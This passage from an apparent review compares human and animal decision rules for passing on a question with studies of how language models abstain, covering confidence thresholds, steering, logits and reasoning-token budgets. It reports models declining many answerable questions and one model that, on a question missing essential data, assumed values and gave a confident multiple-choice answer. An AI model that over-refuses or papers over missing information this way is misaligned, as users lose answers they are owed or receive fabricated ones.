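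Busemeyer and Rapoport compared seven psychological rules with the data, and the most promising was a short-sighted version of the best possible rule. A person following it stops when deciding now looks at least as good as deciding after a few more observations, and ignores anything further ahead. In the coin example, someone who always looked three tosses ahead would behave as though only three were left, and would stop at a lead of three.

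People came much closer to the best policy in a task with moving dots. In *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2024) trained four people to earn as many points per minute as they could, then, without telling them, began cancelling some trials that went on too long. The deadlines would have cancelled about 10% of trials at their original speed, but people sped up and lost fewer than 5%. Response times fell by 34% when the dots had no overall motion and by 9% when the motion was strongest, so most of the time saved came from decisions that were largely guesses.

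The bounds that best explained these choices fell during each decision and were lower after the hidden deadlines began. All four people earned about 99% of the possible maximum, both before and after the change. However, each person's bounds had a different shape, so quite different policies can earn close to the maximum.

Evidence for falling bounds can also be an artefact of the analysis. In *The perils of omitting omissions when modeling evidence accumulation*, Leng, Fengler and colleagues (2026) simulated decisions with constant bounds and a deadline of 1.25 seconds, then dropped the trials that missed the deadline, as many researchers do. When about 5% of trials were missing, the fitted model wrongly showed falling bounds, because dropping late trials removes the slow responses that would have revealed constant bounds. This artefact can't explain the falling bounds in the first phase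 of Kira and colleagues' experiment, which had no deadlines, but it casts doubt on studies that discarded late trials.

People can also hurry too much. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* (Farashahi, Ting and colleagues, 2018), people judged coloured dots while the reward on offer shrank, and tended to answer sooner than was best for them. They did not hurry like this in a gambling task with no dots to judge, where their chance of winning rose with time. The researchers propose that time pressure makes people lose some of the evidence they have already gathered, so waiting seems to bring little improvement. If so, time pressure worsens people's evidence as well as reducing how much of it they require before answering.

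### Adding an option to pass

Suppose that in the earlier coin example a correct answer earns 100 points, a wrong answer loses 300 and a pass scores nothing. Answering then beats passing on average only when confidence is above 0.75. A lead of two gives a confidence of 0.69 and a lead of three gives 0.77, so once the tosses run out, the best choice is to answer with a lead of three or more and pass otherwise.

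The option to pass changes when the last toss is worth taking. When a guess is compulsory, it is worth taking only if the sides are level. When passing is allowed and the sides are level, one should pass at once, because one more toss can't bring confidence up to 0.75. The toss is now worth taking with a lead of two, since another toss in the same direction would justify an answer, and with a lead of three, since a toss the other way would make passing the better choice. With a lead of four or more, one should answer immediately.

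The option to pass therefore stops the bounds for answering from collapsing. With one toss left, somebody who may pass should wait for a lead of four before answering, even though a lead of one would be enough if they had to answer. The option also gives people a reason to give up early on questions that are unlikely to become clear in time.

Passing is less useful without a deadline. Malhotra and colleagues find that somebody maximizing earnings over time should pass only if the questions differ in difficulty and the payoff for passing is carefully set. If every question is equally hard, someone who passes has to start again with no evidence, and might as well have stayed with the first question. Passing can help when difficulty varies because the next question may be easier.

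### Monkeys and the sure bet

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) gave monkeys an opt-out in a task that required them to judge which way dots were moving. The experimenters controlled the strength and duration of the motion. After a delay, the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets, earning a large drop of juice if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. On half the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, and choosing this "sure bet" always earned a smaller drop. The sure bet appeared only after the dots had gone, so the monkey had to attend to every display without knowing whether it could pass.

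Two monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. On trials of similar difficulty, they were more accurate when they had turned down the sure bet than when it was not offered. They must therefore have been passing on the particular trials where their evidence was poor, not just on the kinds of display they had learned tended to go badly.

Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, fitted a rule to similar data from another monkey. The animal passes when its probability of being correct, given the evidence and the time taken to gather it, is below a fixed criterion, which the fit put at 0.63. A monkey that valued the small drop at 63% of the large one would break even at that threshold, ignoring any penalty for errors. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete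 knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, used the same principle to model the original two monkeys' data, with the ratio of the two rewards' values setting the policy.

A good rule for passing can still fail if it relies on inaccurate confidence. Zylberberg and colleagues also made the motion more erratic on some trials without changing its average strength. The monkey was no more accurate on these trials, but it took the sure bet less often. Extra noise pushes the running total away from zero faster, and a large total early in a trial usually means strong evidence. The results were best explained by the monkey converting evidence and time into confidence in the same way on both kinds of trial, which made it too confident on the noisier ones even though its criterion for passing hadn't changed.

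### What less time should do to passing

To see how much more often someone should pass when there is less time, suppose the drift is 0.5, with the usual noise and a fixed viewing time. L is again 3, a correct answer earns 1 point, and the threshold is 0.75.

At time T, the evidence x has a normal distribution with mean 0.5T and variance T. By the earlier formula, confidence in the favoured option is above 0.75 when x is more than 1.10 from zero. The decider answers correctly if x is above 1.10, answers wrongly if x is below −1.10, and passes otherwise.

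| Condition | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 4, may pass | 73% | 67% | 6% | 49 |
| Time 4, must answer | 100% | 84% | 16% | 37 |
| Time 1, may pass | 33% | 27% | 5.5% | 11 |
| Time 1, must answer | 100% | 69% | 31% | −23 |

In this example, cutting the viewing time from 4 to 1 raises the share of questions the decider passes on from 27% to 67%, with the threshold and calibration unchanged. Hurrying mostly reduces the number of correct answers. The share of all questions answered wrongly changes little and never exceeds 7% at any viewing time, because a decider with little evidence rarely becomes confident enough to answer.

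Selective accuracy (accuracy among the questions answered) falls from 92% to 83% because, with less time, more of the answers that pass the threshold only barely pass it. A drop in selective accuracy under time pressure therefore doesn't show that the decider has lowered its threshold.

Somebody who still answered 73% of questions at time 1 would have lowered their confidence threshold for answering to about 0.59. They would answer 19% of all questions incorrectly and score about −2 per 100 questions, slightly worse than passing on everything.

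### People who can skip against the clock

In *The limits of metacognitive control during perceptual decision-making*, Al Dowaji, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use an opt-out in this way. In their first experiment, 24 people had 1.5 seconds to judge which of two squares was flashing more often. They gained one point for a correct answer, and lost one for a wrong answer and three for missing the deadline. In one condition, they could also press the space bar before the deadline to skip the trial for no points. A second experiment, with 26 people, raised the penalty for a wrong answer to three points.

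In the third experiment, 36 people judged whether red or green dots were more common in easy and hard displays, under longer and shorter deadlines. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong or late one lost two. A pretest set each person's difficulty levels and deadlines.

The larger penalty raised skipping from 4.3 to 9.0 trials for every 100 that people didn't skip. Harder displays also raised it. In the third experiment, the rate per 100 rose from 11.0 for easy displays to 17.2 for hard ones with the longer deadline, and from 11.5 to 20.8 with the shorter one. Al Dowaji and colleagues conclude that the deadline had no clear effect, contrary to their prediction and to the worked example. Accuracy was no better with the option to skip in any of the three experiments. They infer that people could tell when they were doing badly but couldn't use skipping to do better.

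In the first experiment, the penalty for a mistake equaled the reward for a correct answer, so the break-even probability of being right was 0.5. With two options, the one that seems more likely always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a calibrated person had no reason to skip, and people rarely did. In the second experiment the threshold was 0.75, so skipping more often was the right response.

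Accuracy was also a weak test of whether skipping helped. The researchers measured it as the share of unskipped trials answered correctly, counting late trials as errors. In the second experiment, accuracy was 83% without the option to skip, and people who had the option skipped about 8% of trials. If every skipped trial would otherwise have been a pure guess, accuracy on the rest would have risen only to 86%. The observed figure was 84%, but accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 6 or 7 percentage points, so a real gain of three points would have been easy to miss.

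Skipping can also improve the score without improving accuracy. On hard displays with the shorter deadline, people gave an average of 37.7 correct answers when they couldn't skip. If they completed all 60 of these trials, they got 63% right, below the 67% needed to break even in that experiment. The average trial therefore lost points, so even skipping at random would have reduced the loss. When people could skip, the average fell to 32.4 correct answers, and those who skipped more had fewer. These results don't show that skipping was a mistake, because a skipped trial can't count as correct. Whether skipping helped depends on points, which the study's accuracy analysis didn't use.

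If anything, people skipped too few trials. They skipped about one in six. In the fixed-time model from the worked example, a calibrated decider who was right on 63% of such trials when forced to answer would skip more than half of them. People may have been overconfident, used too low a threshold or disliked giving up, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The shorter deadline also applied only mild pressure. On hard displays without the option to skip, it reduced the average number of correct answers only from 39.1 to 37.7, whereas the worked example removes three-quarters of the viewing time. Skipping on hard displays rose as expected, from 17.2 to 20.8 per 100, but people differed so much that a small effect would be hard to detect. These results are therefore poor evidence that people ignore lost time when deciding whether to pass.

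Al Dowaji and colleagues suggest that skipping might also not have helped because deciding to skip and pressing the key took time and effort. They point out that people, monkeys and rats have used opt-outs successfully in fast tasks where they could pass by doing nothing and there was no penalty for missing a deadline. They also cite research in which people raised their accuracy by declining harder items.

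In the sure-bet experiments, the monkeys did have to act to pass, but the option appeared after the display had ended, so considering it took no time away from gathering evidence. They passed more often after brief displays, as the worked example predicts. People with a running clock had to judge the dots and decide whether to skip within the same second or two, so they may have had too little time to use the option well, even if they knew when they were unsure.

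## Whether language models abstain by comparing confidence with a threshold

People and monkeys tend to pass when they are unsure, and many of their choices are described well by a rule of passing when confidence falls below a fixed threshold. A language model might abstain for the same reason, or its abstentions might depend mostly on the prompt's wording, the available options or the topic. When pressure leaves a model with less evidence, it should abstain more only if its abstentions depend on its confidence.

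### Recovering a threshold from a model's choices

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most direct test, which had four phases. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, one correct. In the first phase, a model had to pick an option and reply with a single number. The researchers used the probability it gave to that option as its confidence, after recalibrating on 1,000 other questions. The prompt didn't mention abstaining, so this confidence could not reflect a decision to abstain.

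In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, which was to decline to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined 56.6% of the questions.

The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to these choices. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it is

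P(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ)).

Here C is the confidence from the first phase, T is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and τ is the softness of the threshold. If τ were close to zero, the model would answer everything above T and decline everything below it. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 percentage points. At these values, the model declines 73% of questions when its confidence is 57%, and 27% when its confidence is 97%. T is uncertain, since the published coefficients for a version that uses only confidence give 56%.

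Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other predictors, which were how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how much relevant text a Wikipedia search found, and the wording and subject of the question. With all of them in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor.

The same pattern held for three other models, but their thresholds differed. With the same prompt and questions, the implied threshold was about 38% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and about 74% for a DeepSeek model. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The results therefore describe models that abstain fairly often when a prompt gives them the option.

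Abstaining made GPT-4o only a little more reliable, raising its accuracy from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Per 100 questions, it lost about 34 right answers and avoided about 23 wrong ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If its confidence had been calibrated and it had applied a sharp threshold at 77%, more than 77% of its answers would have been right. With a soft threshold, a model also gives many answers in which its confidence is below the threshold.

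### Changing confidence from the inside

These results are correlations, as was an earlier finding that a model's confidence predicts whether it changes its answer after advice. So in the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's activations, the numbers its network computes at each layer. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other to get a direction associated with confidence. They then added or subtracted multiples of this direction while Gemma worked through 500 other questions.

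Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given confidence.

That split is hard to interpret because confidence was measured as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option. A model that always picks its most probable option abstains exactly when this difference is negative, so the measure is nearly the same as the choice it is meant to explain. Steering that only made the abstention option less probable would also count as a change in confidence. The experiment is good evidence that these activations control abstention, but weaker evidence that they represent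 the chance of being right. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as Gemma went from answering a third of the questions to answering 93%, so its abstentions were filtering out few errors.

The researchers also showed each model its first answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did. Yet in all four models they helped to predict abstention even after the researchers had accounted for the probabilities. Recalibrating the probabilities may therefore not be enough to fix a model's own decisions to abstain, because those also depend on something the probabilities don't capture.

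### Telling a model which threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and otherwise to ask a better-informed model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their first-phase confidence still predicted which questions they would decline. In GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's confidence affected abstention by about the same amount.

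However, the models did not apply the stated threshold literally. A model that did so would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence equaled the threshold, and would switch sharply between the two around that point. The table gives the fitted values for a question on which the model is 80% confident.

| Model | Stated threshold at which it abstains half the time | Softness (percentage points) |
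|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 31 |

GPT-4o was much too cautious at this confidence, and raising its stated threshold by ten points improved the accuracy of its answers by only about one point. DeepSeek's threshold was close to the right value, but the model often answered when its confidence was well below the threshold and abstained when it was well above.

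These are older models, and they replied with a single number without reasoning first. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether models that reason at length abstain in the same way.

### What a model's answer scores represent

A threshold works well only if the quantity it applies to helps predict whether the answer is right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible answers before converting them to probabilities, in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. The difference between two answers' logits indicates which one the model favours and by how much. This difference might measure evidence, like x in the drift-diffusion model, or it might be a looser preference that tends to be stronger when the model is right.

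The researchers compared the logit difference with a simple ideal decider. On each trial, this decider receives a single number,

d = Δ + noise,

where Δ is the true strength of the evidence. It chooses according to whether d is positive or negative, and is more confident the further d is from zero. If a model's logit difference behaves like d, it should show four signatures:

- The model chooses an option more often as the evidence for it grows.
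- The logit difference rises steadily with the evidence for one option over the other.
- Among equally difficult trials, larger logit differences go with more correct answers.
- As the evidence gets stronger, the logit difference grows on correct trials and shrinks on errors.

The last and least obvious signature is that as the evidence gets stronger, the average distance of d from zero rises on correct trials and falls on errors. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When Δ is 0.5, the average distance is 1.01 on correct trials and 0.64 on errors. When Δ is 2, it is 2.06 on correct trials and 0.37 on errors. Strong evidence rarely leads to a mistake, and when it does, the noise has usually pushed d only just past zero. The researchers call the plot of these two averages against the strength of the evidence a folded X.

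A model given the same image twice computes the same logits, so it has no noise of this kind. The researchers added noise by generating many images with the same Δ but different irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape. The tasks were to judge which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, showed all four signatures in all three tasks. Two Gemma models and a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3, mostly did too. The one clear exception was Gemma 3 12B on contrast, where the logit difference stayed flat on errors instead of shrinking. The results exclude one task for Gemma 4 12B because its accuracy was near chance. The pattern also appeared when Qwen chose which of two cities had more people, although it was right only 61.8% of the time.

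These signatures don't show that a language model accumulates evidence over time, because the ideal decider produces them from just one noisy measurement. In the basic drift-diffusion model, x is always the same distance from zero when a person reaches a bound, so its final value would not produce a folded X. Language models are more like a person whom the experimenter stops after a fixed viewing time.

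The full pattern did not appear in harder visual tasks. Qwen and Gemini answered questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether two groups contained equal numbers of objects, while the researchers varied how blurred the images were. The logit difference still helped to predict which answers were right, even among images with the same level of blur. But when the models were wrong, the difference stayed roughly flat or grew as the images became clearer. The researchers call this result unresolved because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory no longer makes a definite prediction. This explanation is fair, but it leaves the theory untested on complex questions, where knowing when to abstain probably matters most.

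The experiments also can't establish whether the logit difference reflects how reliable the evidence is. The same difference might correspond to 90% accuracy when the evidence is clear and 70% when it is poor. The monkey in the sure-bet experiment was overconfident in this way when the motion was erratic. A token limit could make a model overconfident too, if cutting its reasoning short made its evidence less reliable without reducing the logit difference enough to match.

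### A good ranking with a badly placed threshold

The same study tested whether Qwen uses this signal to abstain. After each contrast judgement, the researchers showed the model its answer and told it to abstain unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers.

Kumaran and colleagues describe Qwen's abstentions as near-optimal because its decisions matched those of an ideal rule, which abstains on the trials with the smallest logit differences, on 91.6% of trials. Frequent abstention inflates this figure, since two unrelated rules that each abstained on 87.7% of trials would agree on about 78%. If the ideal rule kept as many answers as Qwen did, it also kept about two-thirds of the answers Qwen kept. The selection was still good, and the logit difference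 predicted abstention better than the difficulty of the image did.

Qwen's threshold was far from optimal. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, well above the 60% it was supposed to require. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a penalty of 1.5 points for each wrong answer. With that penalty, answering everything would have scored about 80 points per 100 trials, compared with about 12 for Qwen's policy.

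The researchers chose the 60% wording because it produced a mixture of answers and abstentions. In their trials, more permissive prompts made Qwen keep nearly every answer, and stricter ones made it abstain almost every time. The prompt seems to have set a general level of caution that had little to do with the stated percentage. An engineer could use such a model well by reading its logit difference and choosing the cut-off from labelled examples, rather than relying on the prompt's percentage.

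### How wording and options change abstention

The four-phase study also suggests that the effect of a stated threshold depends on the prompt's wording. The fourth-phase prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the stated threshold was 100%. The main experiment used the paraphrase that worked best, so Gemma's figures in the table above reflect a favourable wording. It might respond much less to a threshold in an ordinary user's prompt.

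Adding an answer option can also have a large effect on whether models abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025; since updated with 2026 models) tested three commercial models on logic problems that all had a definite answer, first with the options "True" and "False" and then with "Unknown" added. On average, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". After the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems on which they had abstained.

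Ling and colleagues conclude that much of this abstention imitates uncertainty without expressing it. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the models were already unsure and declined once they had the option. The problems they abandoned were harder than average, since accuracy without the extra option was 79% overall. With the option, at most 6% of responses were wrong, so about 91% of the answers they gave were right. If a wrong answer costs three points, the models' average score rose from about 18 to about 41 per 100 problems. An answer with a 66% chance of being right is worth giving when the threshold is 0.5, but not when it is 0.75.

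The comparison between tasks is harder to explain with a single confidence threshold. The table shows two of the test sets, FOLIO (true-or-false logic problems) and LogiQA (logic questions with four options).

| Model | FOLIO: accuracy without "Unknown" | FOLIO: "Unknown" chosen | LogiQA: accuracy without "Unknown" | LogiQA: "Unknown" chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 19% | 73% | 4% |
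| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 22% | 51% | 6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88% | 15% | 70% | 7% |

All three models abstained more on the test set where they were more often right. If their confidence were calibrated and they used the same threshold for both test sets, they should have abstained less there. Part of the reason may be that "Unknown" is a standard answer to problems like FOLIO's, where it means that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. When asked why they had abstained, the models cited the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Some apparent abstentions may therefore be wrong answers about the logic, which a grader would miscount. In the open Gemma 4 models, the gap in abstention between versions with and without instruction training largely disappeared at the larger sizes.

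### A signal to abstain that comes too late

Models sometimes answer even when their activations contain signs that they should not. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they produced the first word of a reply. The researchers took the model's highest score for any word that begins an ordinary answer and subtracted its highest score for any word that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference favours answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

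The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive, favouring an answer, for 27% of the unanswerable ones. To find out why, the researchers split the margin into contributions from each part of the network. A median of 5.2% of the parts accounted for most of the margin. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining in later ones. The margin usually moved towards answering until about 80% of the way through the network, and the later shift towards abstaining was often too weak to reverse it.

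This partly resembles a person who decides early and then fails to change their mind. Disabling the parts that favour answering should have made the models abstain more, but it turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. These parts seem both to encourage answering and to help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the activity of these parts. It correctly decided whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models' activity therefore contained information about answerability that their decisions did not fully use. The study covers only questions that can't be answered as posed, so it doesn't explain why models guess when a question has an answer they don't know. Its analysis also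 stops at the first word the models produce, before any lengthy reasoning.

### Reasoning length and human response times

The build-up across a network's layers is a poor match for human deliberation because every token passes through the same number of layers. Reasoning tokens are a closer match because a model can write more of them on some questions than on others, much as a person takes longer over some decisions.

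If reasoning length is like decision time, models should use more tokens on questions that take people longer. Even before reasoning models existed, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that models preferred one answer over another less strongly on questions that people answered more slowly. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that harder dilemmas about which online content to remove lengthened both human response times and models' reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on finding the best explanation for something. The open model GPT-OSS-120B used more reasoning tokens on the questions that took people longer, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time needed to read longer questions.

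The match does not extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built around invented words and found a positive relationship only for OpenAI's o4-mini. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two GPT-OSS models and reported that changing their reasoning budget did not alter how closely their token counts followed human effort.

Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about how models decide when to stop, because a long multiplication takes both a person and a computer program more steps than a short one, and neither needs to weigh noisy evidence. More tokens also don't reliably mean a better answer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) finds that accuracy follows a measure of how much processing individual tokens receive more closely than it follows the length of reasoning.

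### Why reasoning tokens are not independent samples

In Wald's coin example, the tosses are independent once the type of coin is fixed, so the running total can add the evidence from every toss at full weight. Reasoning tokens are not independent in this way, because a model generates each one from the question and all the tokens before it. An error in the third line of a calculation, for example, becomes part of the input to every later line.

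Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and each check of it is right 80% of the time. If three independent checks agree, the odds that they are right are 4³ to 1, or 64 to 1, a probability of over 98%. If the second and third checks merely repeat the reasoning of the first, the probability is still 80%, and a model that treated the three as independent would be far too confident.

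Most reasoning probably falls between these extremes. If every pair of n samples has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent samples. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 samples are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than 5. An early mistake that influences everything after it is worse still, because it acts like the biased drift described earlier, where the error grows with deliberation. One version of this idea is that models lock in an answer early and later tokens mostly support it.

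Unlike a coin toss, which brings in new information from outside, a model's reasoning draws only on the question, its trained weights and some randomness in choosing tokens, unless the model can search or use other tools. The text therefore can't contain information about the answer that wasn't already in the question and the weights. Reasoning helps because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing more tokens lets it work out more of the information it already has. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as a way to carry the state of a calculation from one pass through the network to the next, like intermediate results on a sheet of paper.

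Separate runs on the same question are closer to independent samples, because each is generated without access to the others. But they use the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When Ling and colleagues reran the problems on which models had chosen "Unknown", the models chose it all three times on 66.1% of them. If each rerun had been independent and followed the model's overall abstention rate, the figure would have been 8.2%. Averaging over more runs gives a better estimate of the model's usual response, but that response may still be wrong.

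### How confidence changes during reasoning

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, measured a model's confidence at intermediate points in its reasoning. At each paragraph break or word such as "Wait", they prompted the model for a final answer and used the average probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence. On competition mathematics problems, runs that ended with a correct answer often reached high confidence early and used about 12,000 tokens on average. Runs that ended with a wrong answer used more than 25,000, and their confidence tended to fluctuate. The limit was 32,000 tokens, so some of the wrong runs might otherwise have been longer.

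Slow answers were therefore more often wrong, as they are when people face questions of mixed difficulty. Confidence also tended to rise over time in runs that ended in wrong answers. This rise alone is compatible with evidence accumulation, because in the drift-diffusion model a wrong choice also occurs when the evidence reaches a bound, and confidence in it can be as high as in a right one.

A better reason to doubt the analogy is that confidence separated right runs from wrong ones more clearly early on than later. If each step added independent evidence and the model weighed it correctly, the separation should generally improve. Repeating an early mistake could explain the decline, because each repetition would make a wrong answer look better supported. Selection may also contribute, because easy problems finish early and leave mostly hard ones in the later averages. Either way, high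 confidence late in a long run deserves less trust than the same confidence early on. These models' confidence rose over time, whereas people's usually falls, which partly corrects for difficulty.

There is some evidence that uncertainty affects when models stop reasoning. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning saying that it had finished thinking. Qwen3-32B kept reasoning anyway in 2% of school-level mathematics problems and 60% of much harder competition problems. When models continued, the inserted sentence had usually been less predictable to them. This suggests that models continue when their calculation is incomplete, although predictability measures how well the sentence fitted, not how confident the model was in an answer. Suppressing the extra reasoning lowered accuracy on difficult problems.

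### Reasoning about evidence from outside

The analogy with how people accumulate evidence works best when a model receives real observations one at a time. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on a game with four buttons. One button turned red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to say which button was different. The researchers could calculate the best choice at every point, so they could distinguish losses caused by pressing uninformative buttons from losses caused by misreading the results.

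In a comparison of eight models at low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced the loss from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from choosing buttons poorly by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, models' success rate rose by an average of 40 points as games lengthened from 2 to 15 presses. Models that had to reply with a single token saw just as many results but made little use of them, and their success rate rose by only about 3 points.

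In this task, the button presses are the samples of evidence, and the reasoning tokens determine how well a model uses them. With fewer tokens, each observation contributes less to the final choice, so cutting tokens looks more like lowering the drift than lowering the bound. In people, a lower drift leads to overconfidence unless they allow for it. The button task does not show whether models allow for it, because it had no option to abstain and did not ask for confidence.

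## What happens to abstention when the token budget changes

As the earlier examples showed, a calibrated model should abstain more when it has fewer tokens to reason with. Results from experiments on language models are less clear, and two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether extra reasoning helps a model know when to abstain. To compare them, we first need to know how a token limit affects a response.

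### Right, wrong or unfinished

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes three attempts by the open model Qwen3-8B to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. One attempt reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip, ruled out 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when its tokens ran out.

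Had the limit been 2,000 tokens, the only finished answer would have been the right one. A limit of 3,500 adds the wrong answer, so accuracy among finished answers falls from 100% to 50%, although the model is no worse at the problem. In general, if R(B) and W(B) are the shares of attempts that finish right and wrong within B tokens, accuracy among finished answers is

R(B)/(R(B) + W(B)).

This can fall as B grows, even though R(B) can't. Jiang and colleagues therefore estimate the shares of right, wrong and unfinished responses together at every budget.

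An unfinished response is not an abstention. It doesn't result from a judgment that an answer would be too risky, and it gives the user neither an answer nor an explanation. Many experiments avoid such responses through budget forcing, which ends the model's reasoning at the limit and makes it write an answer. Some also insert the word "Wait" to extend reasoning that would otherwise end early.

Asking a model in the prompt to keep to a limit is much less reliable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school-level mathematics problems when asked to use 256, and 735 when asked to use 1,024.

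Tight token limits do not always reduce accuracy. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy with 256 tokens of reasoning as with no limit on two mathematics test sets, GSM8K and MATH-500. On problems from AIME, a much harder American competition, accuracy did not level off as the budget grew. We can therefore learn little from an experiment on budgets unless the questions are hard enough for the limit to matter.

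### Two results that seem to conflict

Jurayj and colleagues tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. They used budget forcing to set reasoning lengths from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. Every answer was a three-digit number, and the researchers took the probability the model gave to those digits as its confidence. They then discarded answers with confidence below a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95, rather than having the models choose when to abstain.

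With a confidence threshold of 0, which keeps every answer, accuracy rose with the budget. With a threshold of 0.95, few answers passed at small budgets, but more did as the budget grew. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers also rose, even as it began to solve more problems. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one earned, the 0.95 threshold scored far better than answering everything. The models had similar accuracy when they answered every question, but R1-32B scored much higher with the 0.95 threshold at large budgets because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

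Jurayj and colleagues conclude that more reasoning can help models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Their evidence is a plot of confidence in individual answers on 30 problems, and they don't measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with a statistic such as AUROC. Rising confidence in correct answers would not make them easier to tell from wrong ones if confidence in wrong answers rose just as much.

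Kirichenko and colleagues got a less encouraging result with s1.1-32B, a close relative of s1-32B. They tested it on four sets of mathematics and science questions, stopping its reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Each set mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones that lacked essential information. As the budget grew, accuracy on the answerable questions improved. Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another.

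One of the unanswerable questions is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The question doesn't include the ladder's length or the speed of its base. The model noted in its reasoning that the length was missing, then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres. It finally answered 6√2 metres per second, one of the four options.

A second model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, behaved similarly on two of the four sets. On the other two it usually stopped well before the larger limits, often within 512 tokens, so raising them made little difference. OpenAI's o1, which has settings for reasoning effort instead of an exact budget, showed no consistent trend. Its recall on science questions was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. On two mathematics sets, its recall varied by no more than 0.03 across settings.

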